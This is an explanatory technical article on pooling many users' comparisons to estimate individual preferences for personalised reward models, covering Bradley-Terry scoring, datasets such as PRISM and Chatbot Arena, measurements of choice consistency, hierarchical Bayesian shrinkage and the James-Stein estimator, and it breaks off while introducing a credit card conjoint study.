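# Pooling data across users to learn individual preferences from sparse records

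## What a sparse personal record is, and why records are pooled

Pooling means using many people's choices to estimate the preferences of one of them. Developers of AI systems use it when they want a system to suit each user but have only a few choices from each. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have long had the same problem with customers who rate only a few items. Language models add another difficulty because two users of a chatbot seldom judge the same text. A shop recommends from a fixed list of items, while a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of responses, as *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) points out.

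The basic unit of evidence is a comparison, which is one recorded choice by a user between two responses to the same prompt. A user record is all the comparisons the developer holds for one person. The record is sparse when it has too few comparisons to build a model of that person from it alone.

### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. A participant asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The log records that choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the right name, the fuller answer or the caution. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward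 Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this the problem of preference attribution. It makes a short record even less informative than its length suggests.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that predates all of this. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

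P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73.

Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each choice a user made. In the example, a user who chose A adds 0.31 to the sum and a user who chose B adds 1.31. The developer then uses the trained reward model in place of people, training the chatbot to write responses that the model scores highly.

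### How much each person leaves

PRISM has the most detailed records of individuals. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four different models responded to the opening prompt. The participant rated each response on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two responses a turn.

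Ratings can be converted into comparisons by pairing the rated responses. Ryan and colleagues formed every possible pair within a turn, then dropped those whose ratings differed by less than 10 per cent. Four rated responses make six pairs, but counting the pairs overstates the evidence because they contain no more information than the four ratings. The number of ratings is a more cautious measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses 29,347 rated opening responses from 1,396 PRISM participants, about 21 per person.

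Each item in Reddit TL;DR consists of a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and an annotator's choice between them. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this dataset alongside PRISM and treats each annotator as a user.

Chatbot Arena is a free public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) built to rank language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site's leaderboard also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but it scores each language model instead of each response. The public log labels each "user" with an identifier derived from the voter's network address, so colleagues who share an office connection can look like one person, and one person with a phone and a laptop can look like two (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting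 Pickier*).

| Dataset | Selection of users | Users | Record per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | At least 6 dialogues (Cai and colleagues) | 1,287 | About 6 dialogues |
| PRISM | At least 5 pairs, plus two filters on content (Ryan and colleagues) | 723 | Median of 22 pairs |
| Reddit TL;DR | At least 50 annotations (Cai and colleagues) | 40 | About 3,750 pairs |
| Chatbot Arena | None, to January 2024 (Chiang and colleagues) | 90,051 | 2.7 votes (243,329 divided by 90,051) |
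| Chatbot Arena | At least 5 pairs, plus two filters on content (Ryan and colleagues) | 131 | Median of 7 pairs |

The figure of 2.7 votes is the most relevant because it describes people who weren't paid to stay. Even that figure overstates how often a person picks a winner, since about 17 per cent of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied were "both are bad". Ryan and colleagues began with a public Arena release of 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users and ended with 131 people, about one in a hundred, which also changes whose preferences remain in the data.

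Arena kept growing, to 1.8 million votes by August 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), to over 3 million by the following spring. A larger total lengthens individual records only if the same people come back. Some do, and Chen and colleagues could follow 24,508 identifiers over at least a month. They found that these voters grew harsher with time, choosing "both are bad" more often for the same pairs of unchanged models. But across all voters in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to verdicts on a fixed scale when pooling evidence from different people and dates.

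Reddit TL;DR has the opposite defect. Its records are long, but they come from only forty people. To make the records sparse, Cai and colleagues cut the training data to 100 or 150 pairs for each annotator, and to 50 for the annotators they held out to stand in for new users. Such an experiment can show how well a method works with short records, but with only forty annotators, it is weaker evidence of how well the method would work across the variety of a large public.

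PersonalLLM avoids both limits by using simulated users. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 prompts with eight responses each and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward model scores. In a simplified example with two reward models, the first scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 1.6 and B 1.4, and so prefers A. A user who weights the same scores at 0.5 each gives A 1 and B 2, and so prefers B.

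The experimenter can create any number of such users and give each a record of any length. Zollo and colleagues used 1,000 new users with feedback on five prompts each, and a database of 10,000 past users with feedback on fifty each. The experimenter also controls how much users differ by setting a parameter of the Dirichlet distribution from which their weights are drawn. Users' tastes become more alike as the value rises, and at very low values each user nearly copies one of the ten reward models. *PAFO* (2026) uses a very low value, 0.001, for 100 users with 20 samples each, so its population consists of roughly ten types of user, repeated.

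Zollo and colleagues do not claim that PersonalLLM's simulated users closely resemble real ones. A more specific reason for caution is that every simulated user's taste is a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions. Some pooling methods assume that people's tastes have this form, so their assumption is true of PersonalLLM's users by construction.

### What a single model does with a divided public

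The simplest response to short records is to put all the comparisons together, ignore who made them, and fit one reward model. This is called complete pooling, and it is the standard way to train a chatbot on human feedback. It has a lot of data to work with, and it is hard to improve on where people agree, for instance about facts or safety.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a system cannot tell users apart. Suppose 51 per cent of users prefer answer A to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer answer B. The system can always give A, in which case 49 per cent of users get the answer they do not want every time. Or it can give A and B in proportion to their support, in which case every user gets the wrong answer about half the time. The second option satisfies slightly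 fewer requests overall, 50.02 per cent against 51 per cent (0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002).

More data from more people would not help, because the model's average is already correct. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 51 per cent preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.04, close to the zero it would give if nobody preferred either answer. If the system can identify the user, it can resolve the conflict by giving A to those who want A and B to the rest.

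Barreto and colleagues state the gain in general terms. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers A. Without knowing the user, the best policy succeeds with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over users. With the user known, it succeeds with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller but can be equal. Suppose every user picks A on 51 per cent of occasions. The totals are again 51 to 49, but knowing the user does not improve the success rate. Distinguishing this population from the earlier one requires repeated choices by the same people, because the two can look identical in comparisons that are not linked to users or in a single comparison from each person.

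Real users can disagree more than those in the example. In PRISM's representative US sample, Kirk and colleagues found that the most popular language model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's top choice in the opening turn. Some of this disagreement reflects differences in prompts rather than taste, because participants wrote their own and language models are better at some topics than others.

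Complete pooling also produces larger errors for some users than for others. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, show that fitting one unrestricted reward model amounts to majority voting, because the fitted probability for each pair of responses is the share of choices that went each way. They also prove that when a larger and a smaller group differ, the fitted probability is further from the smaller group's true preference than from the larger group's, and that the smaller group's error increases as the larger group grows. If 80 per cent of users prefer A with probability 0.9 and the other 20 per cent with probability 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.76, which is wrong by 0.14 for the majority and by 0.56 for the minority. With a 90 to 10 split, the errors become 0.07 and 0.63.

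### Separate models, and the middle course

With no pooling, the other extreme, each user gets a separate model fitted only to their own record. Other users' preferences don't distort the estimate, and this can work well with thousands of comparisons per person, but it goes badly wrong with three. If a user chose the longer response in all three of their comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model with a single adjustable weight on length fits better with every increase in that weight. The weight therefore grows without limit, and the model becomes certain that this user will always choose the longer response. Yet someone who did not care about length would make all three choices in the same direction one time in four. This is overfitting, which Cai and colleagues give as the reason for not training a separate model on each user's few comparisons. Without pooling, there is also no basis for predicting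 the choices of a new user who has no record.

Partial pooling estimates each user's preferences from both their own record and the population. It starts from the population prior, the distribution of preferences across users. If most people lean slightly towards longer responses, three long choices in a row are unremarkable, so the estimate for the user above ends up a little above average but far from certain. If the user chose the longer response three hundred times in a row, the prior would barely affect the estimate. Shrinkage is the movement of an estimate from the user's own record towards the population average. Its size depends on how long and how noisy the record is, and on how much people differ.

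Partial pooling also produces errors, and they fall on people with unusual tastes. If the user who made the same three choices belongs to a population that mostly wants short answers, but really does want long ones every time, the estimate will be too moderate until the user's record is long enough to outweigh everyone else's. Three choices are too few to distinguish an unusual person from an ordinary one on an unusual day. The prior pulls the estimate toward what an ordinary person would want, which is usually right but repeatedly wrong for the same people. Pooling this way reduces random error for most users at the expense of a predictable error for some.

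Pooling methods differ in what the users share. Hierarchical Bayesian models share a population prior, which is learned from all the records at once and used as the first estimate for each person. Barreto and colleagues' form of collaborative filtering shares reward features, which are scoring functions learned from everybody's comparisons, so that only a few weights have to be estimated for each person. Meta-learning, which Cai and colleagues use, shares a starting point for training, chosen so that brief further training on a new user's few comparisons is enough to fit the model to that user.

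## Deciding whether individual estimates are worth making

Individual estimates take work to fit and introduce their own errors, so a developer should first find out how much they could improve on a single shared model. That takes three measurements: how often users disagree about the same pair of responses, how often a user makes the same choice when shown a pair again, and how well the shared model already predicts each user's choices. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between a user's consistency and the shared model's accuracy the "room for personalization".

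### The three measurements

A developer can measure disagreement by showing the same pairs to many users and counting the pairs they disagree on. Dong and colleagues count a pair as controversial if any user differs from the others, and as highly controversial if at least 30 per cent of users differ from the majority. If nearly everybody agrees, complete pooling is already adequate. Chatbot logs rarely contain such shared pairs, so measuring disagreement usually requires a small separate study.

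To measure consistency, the developer shows users some pairs they judged a few days before, hiding their earlier choices and shuffling the left and right positions. For the third measurement, the developer trains the shared model and calculates its per-user accuracy, the share of each user's held-out comparisons that it predicts correctly.

Suppose each user has a favourite in every pair of options and picks it 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of choices come from slips and passing moods, which can't be predicted from the record. Even a model that always predicted the user's favourite would be right only 80 per cent of the time. If the shared model is right 70 per cent of the time, individual estimates can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The actual gain will be smaller, because a short record doesn't contain enough choices to infer all of a user's favourites.

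Some of those 10 points may not require individual estimates. If the majority's favourite matches the average user's choice 76 per cent of the time, a better shared model could raise accuracy from 70 to 76 per cent, and only the last 4 points would depend on knowing who is choosing.

A repeat study does not observe the 80 per cent directly. It observes how often two choices by the same user match, and the user can slip on either occasion. If a user picks the favourite with probability q, and the slips are independent, the two choices match with probability

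q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.8 this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68, so a match rate of 68 per cent is compatible with a ceiling of 80 per cent, but also with a lower one. A user who is certain about 36 per cent of pairs and indifferent about the rest would also match their own earlier choice 68 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but no model could predict that user's choices more than 68 per cent of the time.

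If the match rate m is at least one half, the ceiling is between m and (1 + √(2m − 1))/2. For example, a match rate of 80 per cent means a ceiling between 80 and about 89 per cent. If the shared model is at 70 per cent, the most that individual estimates could add is between 10 and about 19 percentage points.

### How reliably people repeat a choice

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same language model responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct measurement. Participants compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of cases. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called a response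 "much" better and 58.6 per cent where they had first called it "slightly" better.

By the formula above, 68.0 per cent puts the ceiling between 68 and 80 per cent. With only 75 judgments, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way even if they were independent, which they are not, because they come from the same ten people. A margin of 5 points would take about 330 repeats, which a developer could spread over many users at two or three each.

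The same study allows a rough version of the whole check. Its reward model takes each user's stored memories as input but applies the same weights to everyone. It correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the strong preferences of people whose data were not used in training. Users repeated their strong preferences 73.9 per cent of the time, so the ceiling on accuracy lies between 74 and 85 per cent, and individual weights could add 1 to 12 points. A third or fourth judgment of the same pair would narrow that range by helping to separate the pairs on which a user is certain from those on which the user is indifferent.

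Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger repeat study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, though not on language model outputs. They asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, over three to five sessions. People changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. These figures make people look steadier than they are, because they count only departures from a person's more frequent answer. By this measure, someone who answered the same question six times by tossing a coin would change their answer only about 34 per cent of the time. Models predicted unstable people less well, with error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than for stable people.

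People's answers also depend on how the question is put. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. Each talked to four language models side by side, then rated and ranked them. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. No time had passed between the two answers, so the inconsistency comes from the difference between rating and ranking, or from carelessness.

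Broad wishes seem to last longer than single choices. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their 2023 descriptions of how an AI system should behave, 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still held. But asking people whether they still agree with their earlier words is a weak test. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. Wu did not ask them to choose again, so the experiment gives no ceiling. Its result is still a good reason to hide users' earlier choices in a repeat study rather than ask whether they stand by them.

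PRISM also contains accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two nearly identical items. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9 per cent of these cases, but for the median participant the share was 56.4 per cent. For both figures to be right, a few people must have supplied most of the consistent cases, so the lower figure is a poor guide to a typical user. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

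Users sometimes change a rating because they have learned more about the response. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with language models over two weeks and rated some of them again later. Some revised a rating after running the code or cooking the recipe the model had given them. A developer should treat such a revision as better evidence than the first rating. To measure the ceiling, it is safer to repeat pairs that users have had no chance to try out between ratings.

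### Why disagreement is not enough

Noise alone can produce a high rate of disagreement, so disagreement by itself does not justify individual estimates. If five users tossed a coin for every pair, they would split on 94 per cent of pairs, and 62.5 per cent of pairs would count as highly controversial, although the users would have no individual preferences to learn. Five users with identical tastes who each slipped one time in ten would still split on 41 per cent.

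Comparing two match rates on the same pairs separates these cases from real differences. The first is how often a user agrees with their own earlier choice, and the second is how often two different users agree. If both are 68 per cent, knowing who is choosing doesn't help predict the choice. If the first is 68 per cent and the second only 55, the 13-point gap reflects something lasting about individuals.

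Lasting differences between annotators can still come from a vague instruction rather than from different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently and so pass every repeat test. If the instruction is the cause, clearer wording would be a simpler fix than a personal model. But someone who reads "helpful" as informative may also want informative answers from a chatbot. The labels alone cannot show which is the case, though asking annotators how they read the question might.

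Inconsistency can be mistaken for a personal trait. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that its less consistent annotators rated prompts 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. A model of individuals would estimate that these people are more tolerant of harmful content. Some may be, but careless ratings also tend to fall near the middle of a scale, which would lower the average if most of the prompts are plainly harmful. The effect is large enough to matter, since removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

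Repeating a pair cannot show whether a preference carries over to other prompts. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests this by giving a language model some of one rater's past judgments as examples and asking it to predict that rater's other judgments, then repeating the test with other raters' judgments as the examples. With eight examples, the rater's own judgments gave an accuracy of 50.1 per cent on harmlessness and 52.5 per cent on helpfulness, compared with 46.0 and 48.3 per cent for other raters' judgments. With one example, the advantage on harmlessness disappeared.

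The individual information in those records therefore added about four points. Part of that may reflect a rater's habit of favouring one label rather than taste. On the harmlessness items where at least two of three raters agreed, always guessing a rater's most common label was right 50.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the method (49.0 per cent). A developer can run this kind of swap on existing records without asking anyone to repeat a choice.

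### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues tested whether such properties of a dataset predict the gains from personalisation. They used the five most prolific annotators from Reddit TL;DR, eight simulated users from PersonalLLM (each a single reward model), and six simulated users from P-SOUPS. The P-SOUPS users disagree by design, with opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

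| Dataset | Controversial pairs | Highly controversial pairs | Users' agreement with the majority vote | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | Perfect, by construction |
| PersonalLLM | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | Perfect, by construction |
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |

The next table gives the average accuracy of each method with the smallest and the largest training sets. The smallest had 1,000 samples, and the largest had 100,000 for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS.

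| Method | How it treats users | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | Ignores them, with no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Vanilla reward model | Complete pooling | 68%, 74% | 59%, 64% | 50%, 49% |
| Conditional reward model | Adds the user's identifier to the prompt | 71%, 72% | 59%, 61% | 51%, 50% |
| Individual reward model | No pooling | 74%, 86% | 56%, 62% | 74%, 80% |
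| Retrieval (RAG) | Shows a language model three similar past comparisons by the user | 50%, 51% | 48%, 49% | 50%, 48% |
| Variational Preference Learning (VPL) | Infers a compact description of the user from their comparisons | 68%, 74% | 60%, 64% | 57%, 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | Uses meta-learning to adapt from a few comparisons | 72%, 81% | 50%, 59% | 49%, 51% |
| Personalized reward model | Learns a set of numbers for each user alongside a shared model | 74%, 88% | 57%, 68% | 55%, 86% |

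With the largest training sets, the personalized reward model beat complete pooling by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The gains were larger in datasets with a higher share of controversial pairs, but they did not track the share of highly controversial pairs, which is higher in TL;DR than in PersonalLLM. Three datasets are too few to tell which share better predicts the gain, especially since TL;DR is also the only one with human users.

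The simulated users of P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM never contradict themselves, so their ceiling is 100 per cent and a model can in principle learn every disagreement. Nobody had measured the consistency of the TL;DR annotators, so Dong and colleagues could not calculate how much room there was for personalisation among the only real people in their study. They suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, and the repeat studies above give little reason to assume that it comes close to that figure.

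*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has the same limitation. In this benchmark, written criteria for each user determine which response is better. A language model that could read the criteria chose correctly 98 to 99 per cent of the time, while the best reward model reached 75.94 per cent. The gap of more than 20 points shows that reward models are bad at inferring the criteria, but it doesn't measure how much better they could get at predicting the choices of people who match their own earlier choice 68 per cent of the time.

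The TL;DR results also show why the quality of the shared model needs checking first. The majority vote agreed with each annotator 81 to 87 per cent of the time, but the vanilla model reached only 64 per cent. The majority's figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards it. Still, it suggests that much of the vanilla model's shortfall came from failing to learn what most annotators wanted. The pre-trained model, with no training on these annotators, scored 65 per cent, and only the personalized reward model did better.

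Separate models came second on both synthetic datasets, but they had far more data per user than most systems will ever hold. Even if the sample counts are totals for all users, the largest training sets contained about 12,500 comparisons per user for PersonalLLM, 8,300 for P-SOUPS and 7,000 for TL;DR. On PersonalLLM, the accuracy of separate models rose from 74 to 86 per cent as the data grew. On TL;DR, they did slightly worse than complete pooling with both the smallest and the largest training set. A typical PRISM or Arena record is much too short for separate models to do as well as they did on the synthetic users.

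#### New users, one minority user and side effects

Dong and colleagues also simulated new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. The vanilla model, which ignored these comparisons, was right 74 per cent of the time. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75 per cent. Training the vanilla model further on the new user's comparisons lowered its accuracy to between 71 and 73 per cent. GPO reached 83 per cent with 30 comparisons and 85 per cent with 100, the latter equal to a separate model trained on a full dataset. Many real users leave fewer than 30 comparisons, and real users' choices would not be perfectly consistent.

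A developer who looks only at the average room for personalisation can miss the user with the most to gain, so the shared model's accuracy needs checking user by user. The eighth PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority vote only 33 per cent of the time, and the vanilla model predicted this user's choices with 35 per cent accuracy, worse than chance. A separate model reached 71 per cent and GPO 81 per cent, but the personalized reward model, the best on average, reached only 57 per cent. This is one simulated user, however, and GPO was only 46 and 49 per cent accurate for two of the others.

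Dong and colleagues last tested for side effects using RewardBench, a general test of reward models with sections on safety, reasoning and chat. They report that personalisation can lower safety and reasoning performance by up to 20 per cent. On P-SOUPS, separate models fell from 92 to 82 per cent on safety, from 84 to 77 on reasoning and from 96 to 76 on ordinary chat. But the vanilla model, trained on the same data without personalisation, fell further, to 70, 58 and 65 per cent. The damage therefore seems to come from training on these preferences rather than from separating the users. On TL;DR, separate models lost nothing on safety or reasoning. It makes sense to run such a test on both the shared model and the individual ones, and to compare them with the model before training.

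#### A test with returning users

Kirk and colleagues trained one chatbot on the pooled PRISM preferences and another that also learned a representation of each participant. Returning participants who had supplied the preferences then talked to both without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled chatbot 4.33 points above the original model and the individual one 5.78 points above it. Pooled training alone therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement. When participants ranked the chatbots after a full conversation, the difference between pooled and individual training was not statistically significant.

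One possible reason is that people's prompts already reveal something about their preferences. If participants returned to the same topics, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, the pooled chatbot could suit them without information about who they were. Both trained chatbots also wrote longer responses, which participants tended to prefer. When the researchers adjusted for length, the individual chatbot kept a significant advantage over the original model on every main measure, while the pooled chatbot lost more of its advantage. Individual training added little for these users, but longer responses don't fully explain its benefit.

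## Estimating one person with a hierarchical Bayesian model

If individual estimates could be useful, the developer still has to decide how much to trust each short record. A hierarchical Bayesian model lets the developer calculate this. Its lower level describes how a user's choices depend on that user's preferences, and its upper level is the population prior.

### How much weight a short record gets

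The calculation is simplest when each of a user's n observations equals the user's true value for one quantity, such as how much they value detail in a response, plus random noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance s², and true values are normally distributed across users around the population mean with variance t².

The average of the user's own observations has an expected squared error of s²/n. The population mean, used as a guess for the same user, has an expected squared error of t². A compromise that gives the user's own average a weight of w, and the population mean the remaining 1 − w, has an expected squared error of

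w²(s²/n) + (1 − w)²t²

There is no cross term because the noise in a record is independent of how unusual the user is. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means w(s²/n) = (1 − w)t². Solving for w gives

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Bayes' rule gives the same estimate as the mean of the posterior distribution, which describes how probable each possible value is for this user, given the user's record.

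The population mean gets as much weight as s²/t² observations from the user. If s² is 4 and t² is 1, that is four observations, so a user with four observations gets w = 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. The user's own average and the population mean would each have an expected squared error of 1. The estimate halfway between them has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| Observations | Weight on own record | Error with no pooling | Error with partial pooling |
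|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Complete pooling, which ignores who the user is, has an error of 1 in every row. With one observation, partial pooling is only slightly better than complete pooling, and with 36 observations it is only slightly better than a separate estimate. Its advantage over both is greatest at intermediate numbers of observations. These errors are averages over users, and the error is larger for a user far from the population mean.

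### Estimating how much users differ

In practice the developer has to estimate s² and t² from the records. The spread of each user's observations around that user's average gives s². The variance of these averages across users is t² + s²/n, because it includes both real differences between users and noise. Subtracting s²/n leaves t².

Suppose 1,000 users leave four observations each. Observations within a record have a variance of 4, and the users' averages have a variance of 2. Noise contributes 4/4 = 1 to the variance of the averages, and subtracting it from 2 gives an estimate of 1 for t². The standard error of this estimate is about 0.09, even though no single record is very informative. With only 20 users it would be about 0.67, and the subtraction could easily give a value near zero. If the result is negative, the usual remedy is to set t² to zero, which amounts to complete pooling.

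Each user needs more than one observation, because with only one per person the developer sees a total variance of 5 and cannot tell how much of it is noise. Very long records are not ideal either if they mean fewer users. Collecting the same 4,000 observations from 100 people, at forty each, would raise the standard error of t² to about 0.16.

If the developer sets t² too low, the estimates shrink too far. Taking t² to be 0.25 when it is really 1 reduces w from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the average error from 0.5 to 0.68. The model also underestimates this error, calculating it as 0.2. Setting t² four times too high gives the same average error, 0.68, but however high the assumed t², the average error never exceeds that of separate estimates. There is no such limit when the assumed t² is too low. If the true t² were 9 and the developer assumed 0.25, the average error would be 5.8, nearly six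 times that of separate estimates.

One way to make this mistake is to calculate t² from estimates that have already shrunk. In the example, the shrunken estimates have a variance of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, half the true value. Repeating the calculation with 0.5 as the new t² would give estimates with a variance of 0.22, and further rounds would bring t² toward zero. A correct calculation adds back the missing half, which is the remaining uncertainty about each user.

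### Total error and individual error

The argument so far assumes that users come from a normally distributed population. James and Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage can lower the total error even without that assumption. Efron and Morris explain the result and test it on data in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975).

Take k quantities, where k is at least three, and measure each once with independent normal noise of variance 1. Choose a guess for each quantity in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the guesses. The James-Stein estimate of each quantity is

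guess + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (measurement − guess)

The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of k. The James-Stein estimates have a lower expected error whatever the true values are, and it falls to 2 if every guess is exactly right. The multiplier in the formula is an estimate of w. If the guesses are poor, S is large and the estimates stay close to the measurements. If S is less than k − 2, the multiplier is negative, and replacing it with zero lowers the expected error further.

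In their best-known example, Efron and Morris predicted the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 times at bat. They transformed the early averages so that each had a noise variance close to 1, then shrank them toward the group average, giving a player's own record a weight of only 0.209. On the transformed scale, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, a factor of 3.5.

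The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson, for instance, began the season at .178. The method predicted .244 for the rest of the season, and he hit .316. It did worse for three players, including Roberto Clemente. He began at .400, the method predicted .290, and he hit .346, so his early average missed by .054 and the prediction by .056. Efron and Morris had included Clemente, already known as an exceptional hitter, to test the method on an extreme case.

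The James-Stein guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error for each quantity. For a single quantity, the expected error can be as much as about k/4 times that of the raw measurement. For these 18 players, the worst case was 4.6 times. The possible harm to one individual therefore grows as more individuals are added, even while the total error improves. Efron and Morris chose their examples expecting the method to do well, so the factor of 3.5 is not a typical gain.

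All 18 players had 45 times at bat, but users rarely leave records of equal length. Efron and Morris adapted the method to unequal samples for a study of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's rate was 29 per cent above the rate expected from its age structure, but because its sample was small, the estimate shrank to 3.5 per cent above. Another city's rate was 21 per cent above, but its sample was much larger, so its estimate shrank only to 19 per cent and ended up higher than the first city's.

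The toxoplasmosis data also show how uncertain an estimate of the between-unit variance, t², can be. With 36 cities, its likely values ranged from about 0.004 to 0.037, a ninefold difference. Yet at both ends of that range and at the best estimate, the expected error of the raw rates was 1.7 to 7 times that of the shrunken rates. Shrinkage can therefore be worthwhile even when the estimate of t² is rough.

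### From measurements to comparisons

A comparison has two possible outcomes, and several features of the responses, such as length or formality, may influence which one occurs. Let d list the differences between responses A and B on each feature, and let b list the user's weights on those features. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding difference and adding the results gives b·d, which replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula.

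The population prior is now a multivariate normal distribution with a mean m, which lists the average weight on each feature, and a covariance matrix V. The diagonal of V contains the variance of each weight across users, and the other entries describe how the weights vary together. The most probable b for a user minimises

Σ −ln(p) + ½(b − m)ᵀV⁻¹(b − m)

where p is again the probability of each recorded choice. The first part is ordinary logistic regression, and the second is a penalty that increases with the distance between the user's weights and the population mean. For a single weight with variance t², the penalty is (b − m)²/(2t²).

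If the responses in each pair differ by one unit of length and the average user has a weight of 0.2, the average user chooses the longer response 55 per cent of the time. For the earlier user who chose the longer response in all three comparisons, the penalty with t² = 1 limits the weight to 1.0, and the predicted probability of choosing the longer response is 73 per cent. With t² = 0.25, the weight is 0.49 and the probability is 62 per cent. After three hundred such choices and with t² = 1, the weight would be 4.3 and the probability almost 99 per cent.

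The table of weights and errors above also applies approximately to choices between two responses. When a user is equally likely to choose either response, and the two differ by one unit on a feature, the choice provides about as much information as a measurement with a noise variance of 4. If t² is 1, the 2.7 votes of an average Chatbot Arena visitor would then get a weight of about 0.4. This weight assumes a single feature, and with several features each choice has to provide evidence about all of them. A choice that was already 90 per cent predictable provides less information, about as much as a measurement with a noise variance of 11.

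Marketing researchers have the same problem with records of household purchases. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, note that such records rarely contain more than 20 purchases per household in a product category. Many households never buy some of the available products. A model fitted only to such a household's purchases usually has no finite best estimate, for the same reason as the model for the user who always chose the longer response. The prior then largely determines the result, so researchers need to choose its form and variance carefully.

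### Using one attribute to estimate another

The covariance matrix lets an answer about one feature change the estimate for another. In *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, Allenby and Rossi study credit card preferences using conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people judge hypothetical products and the researcher infers how much they value each attribute. A regional bank wanted to offer credit cards to people outside its region, and surveyed 946 existing customers by telephone. Each customer made 13 to 17 choices between two cards that differed in only two attributes, such as interest rate and annual fee.

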